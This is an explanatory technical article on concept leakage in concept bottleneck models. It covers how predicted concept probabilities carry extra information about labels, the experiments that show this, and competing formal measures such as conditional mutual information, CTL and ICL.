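# Concept Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models

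## What is a concept bottleneck model, and what does it promise?

A concept bottleneck model (CBM) is a neural network that first predicts a set of concepts that people have named in advance, and then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. Given a photograph of a bird, it might predict "black wings", "black beak" and "medium size", and from these the species "crow". An ordinary image classifier predicts the species directly from the pixels, and the numbers inside it have no agreed meaning. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020) gave the design its name and present form in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, but the idea is older. They cite systems from 2009 that recognised faces and animals from their attributes, though end-to-end networks soon became more accurate.

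Leakage is information about the answer or other concepts that the predicted concepts contain but the true concept values do not. It matters because people build concept bottleneck models to explain and correct answers, and both uses assume that a predicted concept carries no more information than its name suggests.

### Two parts and two promises

The concept encoder g maps the input x, here the pixels of the photograph, to a list of predicted concepts ĉ = g(x), with one entry per concept. The head f maps that list to the predicted label ŷ = f(ĉ). The list is the bottleneck, because the photograph can affect the predicted species only through it. To build a concept bottleneck model, Koh and colleagues take an existing image network, resize one of its layers to have one unit per concept, and add a penalty that trains each unit to predict its own concept. Every training example needs a photograph,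 its true attributes c and its species y, but the trained model needs only the photograph to make a prediction.

*Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez, 2022) names two benefits of the design, one of which is explanation. Someone who wonders why the model answered "crow" can look at the list of attributes, and can also find out what would have changed the answer. *Concept Embedding Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a black bird with a black beak. Changing its size from medium to large, and nothing else, may change the answer from "crow" to "raven".

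The other benefit is that people can correct the model's concepts. If the bird in the photograph is actually large, a birdwatcher who sees "medium" in the list can overwrite it, and the head then recomputes the species. Replacing a predicted concept with a value that a person supplies, then recomputing the label, is called an intervention. Interventions help most when the concepts are easier to judge than the label. For example, most people who can see the colour of a wing cannot tell 200 species apart. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, points to another use, giving the model a hint. A radiologist who already knows of a bone spur can enter it before the model processes the x-ray.

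An intervention changes only the model's value for a concept, so it can help even when the concept does not cause the label. Koh and colleagues give the hypothetical example of a swelling that accompanies arthritis without causing it. Correcting the model's value for the swelling can still improve the predicted severity, because the swelling is evidence of how severe the arthritis is.

*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues, 2021) divides the promises more finely into interpretability (one can see which concepts matter for the label), predictability (the concepts alone suffice to predict the label) and intervenability (replacing predicted concept values with true ones improves the prediction). The promise of explanation depends heavily on predictability, because if the head uses anything besides the named concepts, those concepts are at best part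 of the reason for the answer.

### The usual test bed

Most image experiments in this literature use Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011, or CUB, a set of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species with 312 yes-or-no attributes. Crowdworkers, not bird experts, labeled the attributes, and they disagreed, for example about whether a belly was red or reddish-brown. Koh and colleagues therefore took a majority vote within each species. For example, if more than half of the crows have the label "black wings", every crow counts as black-winged. They then kept only the attributes present in at least ten species, which left 112.

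Later researchers mostly adopted this version, in which two photographs of the same species always have the same concept labels in training, even if one bird is a juvenile or a branch hides its belly. Each species also has a unique profile of attributes, as Espinosa Zarlenga notes, so the true concepts are enough to identify it. Researchers who want to study an incomplete concept set, one that lacks information needed for the class label, have to delete some of the attributes first.

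Koh and colleagues' other task was to grade arthritis from 36,369 knee x-rays, using ten clinical signs, such as bone spurs and narrowed joint space, as concepts. Here, two knees with the same grade can show different signs.

Their results made the promises look attainable. On CUB, their bottleneck models got about 3% of concept values wrong and misnamed the species in 20 to 24% of photographs, against 17.5% for an ordinary network. On the knee task, supplying the true values of just two signs cut the root mean square error from above 0.4 to about 0.3, on a severity scale from 0 to 3. A program, rather than a radiologist, copied these values from the annotations into the model. This is still the standard way to measure interventions, and it amounts to assuming that the person intervening makes no mistakes. On CUB, the program replaced related attributes together, since anybody who reports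 the colour of a wing also determines the values of "red wing", "black wing" and all the other wing colours.

### What the head receives

For each yes-or-no concept, the encoder computes an unbounded score called the logit. The sigmoid function, σ(ℓ) = 1 / (1 + e^(−ℓ)), converts this score into a probability between 0 and 1. A logit of 0 becomes 0.5, a logit of 1.4 becomes 0.80, and a logit of 2.2 becomes 0.90. Rounding the probability at 0.5 gives 0 or 1.

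A designer can connect the head at any of these points. A logit concept reaches the head as the unbounded score, a soft concept as the probability, and a hard concept as 0 or 1. If the encoder computes scores of 1.4 and 2.2 for two photographs of black-winged birds, a head with hard concepts receives 1 for both and cannot distinguish the birds by their wings. A head with soft concepts receives 0.80 and 0.90 and can treat the two birds differently, which makes leakage possible.

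The choice also affects how a person intervenes. To correct a hard or soft concept, they set it to 0 or 1. Logits have no obvious equivalent, because no finite score corresponds to certainty. Koh and colleagues set the score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values on the training data, while Espinosa Zarlenga used fixed scores such as −5 and +5.

### What each part learns from

Koh and colleagues defined three ways to train the two parts, and the field still uses them.

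In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the true concepts from photographs, and the head separately learns to predict species from the true concepts. The head receives the encoder's predictions only at test time.

In sequential training, the encoder learns in the same way. Its weights then stay fixed while the head learns to predict species from the encoder's predictions, including any errors.

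In joint training, both parts learn at the same time by minimising a single loss:

L = L_Y( f(g(x)), y ) + λ · Σ_j L_C( g_j(x), c_j )

The first term penalises a wrong species prediction, and the second sums the penalties for wrong concept predictions. The concept supervision weight λ sets how much the concepts count relative to the label. As λ approaches 0, the model becomes an ordinary network that is not trained to predict the concepts, and as λ grows without limit, it approaches sequential training. Joint training is the only scheme in which errors in predicting the species change the encoder.

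Koh and colleagues chose the λ that gave the highest task accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high, which was 1 for the knee task and 0.01 for CUB. Their loss sums over concepts, so with CUB's 112 attributes, a λ of 0.01 makes the concept term about 1.1 times the average concept loss. If the loss averaged over concepts instead, the same λ would give them far less weight. Values of λ therefore can't be compared across papers without checking how each paper defines its loss.

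### What papers mean by "hard" and "soft"

The terms "hard CBM" and "soft CBM" often describe both the form of the concepts and the training scheme, and papers use them differently. Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, use "hard" only for independent training and "soft" only for joint training, so a gap between their hard and soft models may come from the training, the form of the concepts, or both. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022), *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) and *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) use "hard" to mean that predictions are rounded, whatever the training scheme. *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (2026) counts logits as soft too.

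The table shows usage in the works whose experiments matter most to the debate. It covers those mentioned above and three others: *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021), *Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Ragkousis and Parbhoo, 2024), and *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods* (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025).

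| Work | "Hard" | "Soft", or the nearest term |
|---|---|---|
| Koh and colleagues | No such term; the independent head learns from true 0/1 values | No such term; on CUB the sequential and joint heads receive logits |
| Margeloiu and colleagues | No such term | No such term; they compare the three training schemes |
| Mahinpei and colleagues | One-hot concept values | Any real-valued confidence; the first test uses sequential training with probabilities |
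| Havasi and colleagues | Independent training; the head receives sampled 0/1 values, and the model averages the resulting predictions | Probabilities, under any training scheme |
| Ragkousis and Parbhoo | Independent training, with rounding at test time | Probabilities, under any training scheme |
| Parisini and colleagues | Independent training with 0/1 values | Joint training with probabilities; "logit" means joint training with logits |
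| Makonnen and colleagues | Values of 0 or 1 | Values between 0 and 1; their CBM test uses joint training |
| Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues | "Boolean": joint training with rounding | "Fuzzy": joint training with probabilities |
| Espinosa Zarlenga | No such term; the low-leakage baseline is an independently trained model with probabilities | "Sigmoidal": probabilities, under any training scheme |

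Two extensions of the basic design come up repeatedly. A side channel adds unnamed units alongside the concepts to give the head more information about the input. A concept embedding model (CEM), introduced by Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, represents each concept by a vector instead of a single number. It computes one vector for "present" and one for "absent", then mixes them in proportion to the concept's predicted probability.

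### Information in bits

Arguments about leakage concern how much one thing reveals about another, which information theory measures in bits. Entropy, written H, measures uncertainty. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit before the toss. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has only about 0.47 bits, since a guess of "heads" is usually right, and a two-headed coin has none. In general, H = −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the probabilities p of the possible outcomes. A choice among 200 equally likely bird species has an entropy of about 7.6 bits. A hard (binary) concept can supply at most 1 bit, so a model needs at least eight of them to tell 200 species apart. A concept expressed as a probability with many decimal places is not limited to 1 bit.

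Mutual information is how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another: I(Y; X) = H(Y) − H(Y | X), where H(Y) is the uncertainty about Y and H(Y | X) is the uncertainty that remains once X is known. Suppose a friend looks at a fair coin you cannot see and reports the result. An accurate report gives you 1 bit. If the friend misreports one toss in ten, at random, you get about 0.53 bits, and if the friend answers without looking, you get 0 bits.

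Conditional mutual information, I(Y; Z | X) = H(Y | X) − H(Y | X, Z), measures how much Z tells you about Y once you know X. Suppose Y is the pair of results from two fair coin tosses, which has 2 bits of entropy, and X is the first result. A note Z that repeats the first result adds 0 bits, and a note that lists both results adds 1 bit.

If Y is the species, X the true attributes and Z the encoder's predictions, the same formula gives how much the predictions reveal about the species beyond what the true attributes reveal. Ragkousis and Parbhoo use this quantity, written I(y; ĉ | c), as do Makonnen and colleagues. Replacing the predictions with the photograph gives I(y; x | c). Havasi and colleagues consider a concept set complete when this value is 0, which means the photograph holds no information about the species that the true attributes lack.

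### What accuracy leaves open

Researchers commonly report concept accuracy and task accuracy for a CBM, but high values of both don't prove that the model works as intended. Koh and colleagues already found the two insufficient for judging how well interventions would work. Concept accuracy usually measures only whether each prediction falls on the correct side of 0.5, so predicting "black wings" at 0.80 or 0.90 is equally correct for a black-winged bird. Task accuracy measures only whether the final label is correct, so neither metric shows whether the head has learned to exploit the difference between 0.80 and 0.90.

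Parisini and colleagues trained two soft CBMs on 3dshapes, a set of computer-generated images, with λ at 0.1 for one and 0.01 for the other. Both reached a concept accuracy of 1.000 and a task accuracy of 1.000. The researchers then replaced every predicted concept with its true value and compared each model with a head trained on true concepts. The model with λ at 0.1 matched that head, while the one with λ at 0.01 fell 67 percentage points short. Since the second model's concept predictions were already correct, the intervention did little more than round them to 0 or 1. This made its answers worse because its head had relied on what the rounding removed, so the named concepts had not explained those answers.

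## How can a concept's probability carry information about something else?

The 3dshapes model that fell 67 points short was trained jointly, but an encoder trained on concepts alone also leaks, as Mahinpei and colleagues showed in 2021. Earlier that year, Margeloiu and colleagues had blamed joint training, arguing that an encoder trained only on concepts has "no incentive to learn the targets". An encoder detects a concept by drawing a boundary through the space of possible inputs, and the probability it computes depends on how far an input lies from that boundary. The probability therefore reflects the input's distance from the boundary as well as which side it is on, and a head can use that distance for a different task.

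### A leak in one dimension

Suppose the input is a number x drawn uniformly between −2 and 2. The concept is "x is positive", and the task is to predict whether x exceeds 1. The encoder outputs σ(x), which is defined without reference to the task. It always classifies the concept correctly, because σ(x) is above 0.5 exactly when x is positive.

A head with the hard concept receives 0 for half of the inputs, and "no" is always correct for those. It receives 1 for the other half. Only half of those inputs exceed 1, so either answer is right half the time, and the head's best possible accuracy is 75%. A head with the soft concept can reach 100% by answering "yes" whenever the probability is above σ(1), which is about 0.73.

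The size of the leak is the conditional mutual information I(y; ĉ | c). Once the true concept c is known, the remaining uncertainty about the answer y is 0 bits when x is negative and 1 bit when x is positive, or 0.5 bit on average. Adding the soft concept ĉ removes all of this uncertainty, so the leak is 0.5 bit.

The leak can be larger when the concept is unrelated to the task. Suppose the task is to predict whether x lies between −1 and 1. This is true of half the positive inputs and half the negative ones, so accuracy with the hard concept stays at 50%. With the soft concept, the head can answer "yes" when the probability is between 0.27 and 0.73 and always be right, so the leak is a full bit. A head limited to one threshold could not recover all of it, but a small neural network can apply two.

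A more confident encoder still leaks. If it outputs σ(10x), the threshold for the original task moves from 0.73 to 0.99995, but the inputs keep their order. The leak starts to disappear only when the outputs get so close to 0 or 1 that floating-point rounding makes different outputs equal.

Every input with an output of 0.73 in this example is positive, so the 0.73 does not reflect real uncertainty about the concept. An encoder with accurate probabilities would output exactly 0 or 1 and leak nothing. But real uncertainty can also carry information. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* describes a synthetic data set in which the inputs of one class come from two overlapping clusters, one with the concept and one without. Nobody could tell whether the concept is present in those inputs, so uncertainty about the concept is a sign of the class. Accuracy on this data set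 was 99.7% with soft concepts and 51.9% with hard ones.

With more than one input dimension, the simplest encoder computes a weighted sum of the inputs and applies the sigmoid. The weighted sum projects every point onto a line perpendicular to the boundary, and the sigmoid preserves the order of the points along that line. The same paper illustrates this with four clusters of points in a plane, where the concept is whether a point belongs to the upper two clusters or the lower two. From bottom to top, the clusters have class labels 0, 1, 0, 1, so knowing the true concept does not help predict the class. Hard concepts gave 49.5% accuracy, but soft ones gave 85.6%, because position along the line separates the clusters. The head was a nearest-neighbour rule, which predicts the class from the three most similar training points, so the result does not depend on how well a second network trained.

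### Odd and even digits without any 4s or 5s

Mahinpei and colleagues tested the mechanism on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits. The task was to tell odd digits from even ones, and the only concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5". They then removed every 4 and 5 from both the training and test images and balanced the odd and even digits. The true value of both concepts was "no" for every remaining image, so a head that used them as intended could only guess, with an expected accuracy of 50%.

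The encoder and the head each had two hidden layers of 128 units and were trained sequentially. The head reached 69% on the test images.

To find out how, the researchers compared the two outputs with the first principal component of the images, the direction in pixel space along which the images vary most. Its correlation was −0.72 with the "is a 4" output and −0.67 with the "is a 5" output. That component alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy, so the two probabilities carried some information useful for telling odd from even.

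The set-up is extreme because every label is "no". The encoder cannot learn what a 4 looks like, and its random starting weights probably strongly affect how its outputs vary. Later experiments suggest that the result does not depend on every label being "no". *GlanceNets* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2022) did the reverse and trained the concepts only on 4s and 5s. A linear head could then tell odd from even among the other digits with about 64% accuracy. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* repeated the original test with 3s and 4s as the missing digits and added a comparison with hard concepts. Soft concepts gave 67.3% accuracy and hard ones 50.5%, so in this test the leak depended on the values between 0 and 1.

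Unfamiliar inputs cannot fully explain leakage, because it also occurs in the one-dimensional example and the next experiment, where the inputs don't change. Marconato and colleagues treat leakage as a problem of unfamiliar inputs, which a model could detect and reject. That fits their experiment, where the encoder had to process digits it had never been trained on.

### Concepts with no meaning

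The concept "is a 4" is at least related to whether a digit is even, so Mahinpei and colleagues replaced the concepts with arbitrary ones. They took images of the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, and for each concept drew 784 random coefficients between 0 and 1, one for every pixel. They multiplied each pixel value by its coefficient and summed the results. An image had the concept if its sum fell below a random cutoff drawn from the range of sums in the training images. Such a cutoff defines a flat surface, or hyperplane, through the space of images.

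The task was again to tell odd from even, with sequential training, and the accuracies are averages over ten runs.

| Random concepts | Accuracy with hard concepts | Accuracy with soft concepts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 5 | 72.2% | 80.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 50 | 78.2% | 89.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

A similar network that reads the pixels directly gets 99%. The gap between soft and hard concepts, which the researchers use as a measure of leakage, grows from 3.4 points with one concept to 14.1 points with a hundred.

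The hard concepts also do better than chance, probably because of how the researchers built them. All the coefficients are positive, so each sum mostly reflects how much ink the image contains, and a 0 or a 6 usually has more ink than a 1 or a 7. The concepts are therefore statistically related to the label, even though they mean nothing to a person. Many cutoffs at different heights also work like the marks on a ruler, so a long list of yes-or-no answers can locate an image quite precisely. Mahinpei and colleagues concluded that even hard concepts can carry more information than their designers intend.

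Later theory explains why larger sets of random concepts leak more information. Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, considered k concept scores, each a random weighted sum of d input features, and asked how closely a linear head on those scores can approximate a linear classifier on the features themselves. Their upper bound on the expected squared error is proportional to 1 − k/d, so it falls linearly as concepts are added and reaches zero when k equals d. This makes sense because each score gives one linear equation in the d features, and d independent equations determine all of them.

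In practice, fewer concepts may be enough. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* that natural data tend to vary in far fewer directions than they have features. If the features lie in a flat subspace with m dimensions, and the function that squashes the scores is invertible, as the sigmoid is, then a head with m or more random concepts can invert the squashing, solve the linear equations for the original features, and apply the original classifier to them. Its answers match that classifier's for every input, even though none of the concepts means anything. This doesn't work for hard concepts, because rounding can't be undone. Both proofs concern concept layers with random, untrained weights, so they explain the trend in the table but not its exact figures.

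*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (Park, 2026) repeats the test on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Park shuffled the concept labels among the training images and retrained each model. This kept the labels' frequencies and correlations, but the labels no longer matched the images. A hard CBM's accuracy fell to 1.0%, which is chance. A model whose head takes continuous concept scores as input still reached 65.3%, about the same as with the correct labels. The hard model does worse here than in the digit experiment because a random hyperplane is still a function of the image, whereas a shuffled label is unrelated to it.

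### When wrong concepts beat true ones

Mahinpei and colleagues' experiment shows how easily leakage can mislead someone judging a set of concepts. Each data point has two features and belongs to exactly one of three concepts. About 60% of the points have a positive label, and the boundary between positive and negative cuts across the concepts. A network that receives the true concepts predicts the label with 74.5% accuracy, so the concepts are somewhat informative.

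The researchers then trained an encoder to predict the concepts from the features, without using the label. It picked the right concept for 87.0% of test points. A head trained on its outputs predicted the label with 95.9% accuracy, far better than a head trained on the correct concepts.

Plotting the outputs showed why. Because each point has exactly one of the three concepts, the three outputs vary in only two dimensions, the same number as the original features. The encoder had done little more than bend the data slightly, and the boundary between positive and negative points was still mostly intact. A network that used the features directly scored 99.3%.

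In this version, the last layer of the encoder produced unbounded values. When the researchers applied a sigmoid there and kept the data, concepts and labels the same, the head's accuracy dropped from 95.9% to 89.5%. The sigmoid distorted the boundary and made it harder to learn, although it does not by itself destroy information, since each probability corresponds to exactly one score.

The 74.5% shows that the three concepts miss much of what matters for the label, though the 99.3% and 95.9% alone might suggest that they capture nearly all of it. A quantity that changes by more than six points with the choice of output function cannot be a fact about the concepts. A useful predicted concept is therefore no evidence that the human concept is related to the label. In a medical example from Mahinpei and colleagues, a model's predicted probability of "increased tremors" may be a strong sign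 of Parkinson's disease even if tremors and Parkinson's are not strongly correlated in the data. Checking that correlation requires testing the true values.

The gap between soft and hard concepts can still suggest that the concepts are too coarse. In another of their examples, shoppers buy acidic grapefruit and small apples. Half of all grapefruit and half of all apples sell, so the hard concepts "is grapefruit" and "is apple" do not predict sales. If the soft versions did, an expert could split the concepts into "acidic grapefruit" and "small apple". Researchers now dispute whether this kind of leakage is harmful at all, and Espinosa Zarlenga argues that some of it is benign.

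### When the task shapes the concepts

In all these experiments the leak is passive, because the encoder learns only the concepts and its outputs happen to preserve information useful for the task. Joint training adds an active route. Task errors also change the encoder, which can lower the total loss by encoding the label in its concept predictions. Mahinpei and colleagues also observed this in a jointly trained model of three variables.

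Suppose that half of the black-winged birds in a data set belong to species A and half to species B, that their wings look the same, and that no other concept separates them. Training an encoder on concepts alone does not reward different outputs for the two species, so it might output 0.95 for "black wings" in both cases. The head then can do no better than chance at distinguishing A from B. Under joint training, the encoder can use the shape of the beak or anything else in the photograph to output 0.95 for A and 0.85 for B, and the head can use that difference to separate them. Both values still count as "black wings", so concept accuracy does not change.

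The usual concept loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the concept's true value. For species B, this loss rises from 0.05 to 0.16, which adds about 0.06 to the average over both species. The head can then distinguish the species, which reduces the average task loss by up to 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. With a concept supervision weight λ of 0.01, the higher concept loss adds less than 0.001 to the total loss, and the total still falls overall even when λ is 1.

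*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* attributes the problem to the concept loss, which encourages a unit to contain all the information about its concept but does not penalize it for containing other information. In the worst case, a unit could encode the entire input and still satisfy the loss.

Parisini and colleagues showed active encoding in a simulation with two yes-or-no concepts, where the label is positive if at least one concept is present. When the encoder learned only the concepts, its outputs for the first concept clustered near 0 and 1, with a group of uncertain cases around 0.5. With joint training and λ at 1, these outputs also began to separate by the second concept and the label. With λ at 0.01, their distribution looked more like the label's than the first concept's.

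Both routes seem to contribute to the knee x-ray results of Margeloiu and colleagues, who gave the head only one of the ten clinical signs at a time. When the head received the true value of the tenth sign, its error in grading arthritis was 0.80. When it received a jointly trained encoder's prediction of that sign, the error was 0.44, almost as low as the 0.42 that joint training achieved with all ten signs. With sequential training, the error was 0.75. The researchers considered such results close enough to those for the true values to conclude that sequential models do not learn about the task.

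Given the work of Mahinpei and colleagues, the sequential results may also reflect leakage. With sequential training, the error was lower using the predicted value of a sign than using its true value for nine of the ten signs, and equal for the other. An imperfect prediction should not give a lower error than the true value unless it carries extra information. Averaged over the ten signs, the error was lower with predicted values than with true values by about 0.05 for sequential training and 0.22 for joint training.

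## What counts as leakage, and how does it differ from impurity and incompleteness?

Researchers use "leakage" to mean several things. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* uses it for information about the label that the concept layer passes on but the concept labels don't contain. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* applies it more broadly, to any information from outside the concept set. In this sense, a "black wings" unit that also encodes the colour of the sky leaks, even if the sky has nothing to do with the species.

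Leakage is information that the predicted concepts contain but their true values do not. It is often confused with incompleteness and impurity. Incompleteness is a property of the concepts that people chose to annotate, and would exist even if nobody trained a model. Impurity concerns how well one predicted concept predicts the other concepts.

### Incomplete concept sets

A concept set is incomplete when the input contains information about the label that the true concepts lack, so that I(y; x | c) is above zero. The idea goes back to *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks* (2019), which treats concepts as complete if their scores are a sufficient statistic for a model's prediction, meaning that the rest of the input adds no information about that prediction. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) calls I(Y; X | C) > 0 "task leakage", although the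 condition can hold when every predicted concept equals its true value.

An experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues shows how a gap in the concepts can lead to leakage. They generated each data point from three independent random numbers and gave the model seven features computed from them. The concepts are whether each number is positive, and the label is positive if at least two of the numbers are. If the third concept is removed, the other two still determine the label when they agree, which is half the time. When they disagree, the label depends on the missing concept. The two remaining concepts therefore lack 0.5 bit of information about the label, assuming that the features reveal the sign of the third number.

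The researchers measured performance by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5. A network that received the true values of the first two concepts reached 0.875, the best possible score with that information. A jointly trained CBM with the same two concepts reached 0.999. Each of its two concept units also predicted the sign of the third number, with an AUC of about 0.75, so information about the third number had passed through units labeled as the other two concepts.

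When Parisini and colleagues removed concepts from their data sets, leakage likewise rose in 14 of the 15 kinds of model they tested. But a model with an incomplete concept set need not leak. If both units in the three-number experiment had output exactly the true 0 or 1, nothing would have leaked, and no head could have scored above 0.875.

### Impure concepts

Some correlation between concepts is normal. If birds with black wings usually have black tails, even the true value of "black wings" helps to predict "black tail". *Towards Robust Metrics for Concept Representation Evaluation* (Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues, 2023) therefore defines a predicted concept as pure if it predicts the other concepts about as well as its true value does.

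Their oracle impurity score (OIS) puts a number on this. For every pair of concepts, a small network learns to predict the true value of concept j from the predicted value of concept i, and its AUC goes into a table π(ĉ, c). A second table, π(c, c), holds the AUCs for predictions from the true value of concept i. With k concepts, the score is

OIS = (2/k) · ‖π(ĉ, c) − π(c, c)‖

where the double bars stand for the square root of the sum of squared differences. The score runs from 0 to 1. It rises when a prediction carries too much information about another concept, but also when it carries too little, so a high score can simply mean that the encoder learned the concepts badly.

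Concepts can be impure even when the concept set is complete. When Mahinpei and colleagues trained a model with all three concepts, its units still predicted the signs of the other numbers with AUCs above 0.6. The numbers are independent, so a pure unit would score about 0.5.

Some later papers drop the comparison with the true values. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) measures disentanglement, which is high when each predicted concept is informative about only one true concept. *CBM-Bench* (2026) finds the two predicted concepts that best match each true concept, and counts a wide gap between the two matches as purity. Measures like these can penalise a perfect encoder. If two concepts always agree, both predictions match each true value equally well, so the gap is zero. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues had already objected to disentanglement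 measures because they treat any dependence between concepts as a fault, even though the concepts in CUB are highly correlated.

### Two formal definitions of leakage

Ragkousis and Parbhoo and Makonnen and colleagues define leakage as the conditional mutual information introduced earlier:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Here c is the full list of true concepts and ĉ the full list of predictions.

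The encoder computes ĉ from x, so the predictions cannot add more information about the label than the input would, and I(y; ĉ | c) is never larger than I(y; x | c). Under the conditional definition, a model with a complete concept set therefore cannot leak, and the impure model with all three concepts has zero leakage.

Parisini and colleagues instead compare each prediction with its own true value. Their concepts-task leakage score (CTL) for concept i is

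CTLᵢ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y))

This is the extra information the prediction carries about the label, as a share of the label's total uncertainty. A negative difference counts as zero because it points to poor concept learning, not leakage. Dividing by H(y) keeps the score between 0 and 1 but also makes it depend on the number of classes. One leaked bit gives a CTL of up to 1 if the label has two equally likely classes, and about 0.13 if it is one of 200 equally likely bird species. *CBM-Bench* uses this score as its measure of leakage.

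The interconcept leakage score (ICL) for concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)·H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)·H(cⱼ)))

ICL measures how much more information two concept predictions share than the concepts' true values do, again on a scale from 0 to 1. Averaging CTL over concepts and ICL over pairs of concepts gives one CTL score and one ICL score for the whole model.

*Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) normalises the ICL differently from Parisini and colleagues, dividing both terms by the entropies of the predictions. Suppose two concepts always share the value of one fair coin, and both predictions also encode the same second fair coin. The predictions then share 2 bits and the true values share 1 bit. The formula of Parisini and colleagues gives 2/2 − 1/1 = 0, while the other version gives (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. ICL scores from different papers are therefore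 comparable only if the formulas match.

Espinosa Zarlenga gives a third description of interconcept leakage, in which the prediction for one concept contains more information about a second concept than the first concept's true value does: I(ĉᵢ; cⱼ) > I(cᵢ; cⱼ). The indices i and j must differ, because nothing can contain more information about cᵢ than cᵢ itself. This condition is close to impurity, but ICL can be positive even when it doesn't hold. For example, if the units for "black wings" and "long beak" both encode the colour of the sky, the two predictions share extra information even though neither contains any information about the other concept's true value.

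### Where the definitions disagree

With a single concept, the conditional definition and CTL can agree exactly. In the earlier one-dimensional example, where the concept is "x is positive" and the label is "x exceeds 1", the soft concept leaks 0.5 bit under the conditional definition. This is 62% of the label's entropy of 0.81 bits, and the CTL is also 0.62. The two match because the prediction always reveals the true value of the concept.

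With two concepts, they can give opposite results. In the examples below, c₁, c₂ and u are independent fair coin flips that can all be determined from the input, and the encoder always predicts c₁ and c₂ correctly.

In the first example, the label is the second concept, y = c₂. The unit for concept 2 outputs c₂ exactly. The unit for concept 1 outputs 0.1 or 0.3 when c₁ is 0, and 0.7 or 0.9 when c₁ is 1. Within each pair, the higher value means that c₂ is 1. The true value of concept 1 contains no information about the label, but its prediction determines the label, so the CTL for concept 1 is 1, the maximum. The two predictions share 1 bit and have entropies of 2 bits and 1 bit, which gives an ICL of 1/√2, or about 0.71. Yet I(y; ĉ | c) is 0, because the true concepts include c₂, which already determines the label.

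For the second example, let y = c₁ XOR u, where u is not annotated. The unit for concept 1 outputs c₁ exactly, and the unit for concept 2 uses four values to encode both c₂ and u. Neither prediction alone is informative about the label, because 0 and 1 are equally likely given only c₁ or only u. The CTL is therefore 0 for both concepts. The predictions are also independent of each other, so the ICL is 0. Together, however, they determine the label, while 0 and 1 remain equally likely given the true concepts, so I(y; ĉ | c) is 1 bit. A head that receives the predictions could reach 100% accuracy, compared with 50% for one that receives the true concepts.

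| Quantity | Question | y = c₂ | y = c₁ XOR u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incompleteness | Does the input contain information about the label that the true concepts lack? | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| Conditional leakage | Do all the predictions together add to what the true concepts reveal about the label? | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| CTL | Does one prediction reveal more about the label than its own true value does? | 1 for concept 1, 0 for concept 2 | 0 for both |
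| ICL | Do two predictions share more information than their true values do? | 0.71 | 0 |
| Impurity | Does one prediction reveal more about another concept than its own true value does? | Yes | No |

The conditional definition and CTL disagree because CTL takes the concepts one at a time. The same subtraction applied to the whole list, I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y), gives 0 bits for the first example and 1 bit for the second, as the conditional definition does.

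Each definition can miss a misleading explanation. When y = c₂, a head can predict the label from the unit for concept 1, so a user would credit an irrelevant concept even though the conditional leakage is zero. Mahinpei and colleagues found a milder form of this problem, in which a trained head made the first of their three concepts look more important than it was. When y = c₁ XOR u, the head can rely on u, a coin that is not one of the named concepts, while CTL and ICL are both zero. A low score under one definition is therefore weak evidence that the concepts mean what their names suggest.

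The choice of definition also changes how we interpret published results. In one simulation by Parisini and colleagues, the label is positive if at least one of two concepts is present. They describe their soft models as leaking, which is correct by their own definition. By the conditional definition, however, leakage is zero for every model they could have trained, because the concepts determine the label.

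None of these quantities depends on what the head does with the information. Ragkousis and Parbhoo write of information "used to predict" the label, but their formula measures only whether it is available. In an extreme case from *Measuring What Matters* (2026), a model called ECBM had a CTL of 0.0017 and an ICL of 0.0000, compared with 0.0523 and 0.0124 for an ordinary CBM. The paper attributes ECBM's low scores to the fact that it predicts the label from the image and not from its concepts, so the concepts don't explain its predictions even though they have almost no leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga avoids this problem for side channels by counting them as part of the concept representation, so that any information about the label that passes through them can count as leakage.

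### Looking at the wrong part of the image

An encoder can also predict a concept from unrelated pixels. For models trained on CUB, Margeloiu and colleagues made saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most affect an output. The maps for "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, and those for "leg color" missed the legs. This happened with independent training as well as joint training, so training the encoder to predict species cannot be the whole cause. The researchers cautioned that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs.

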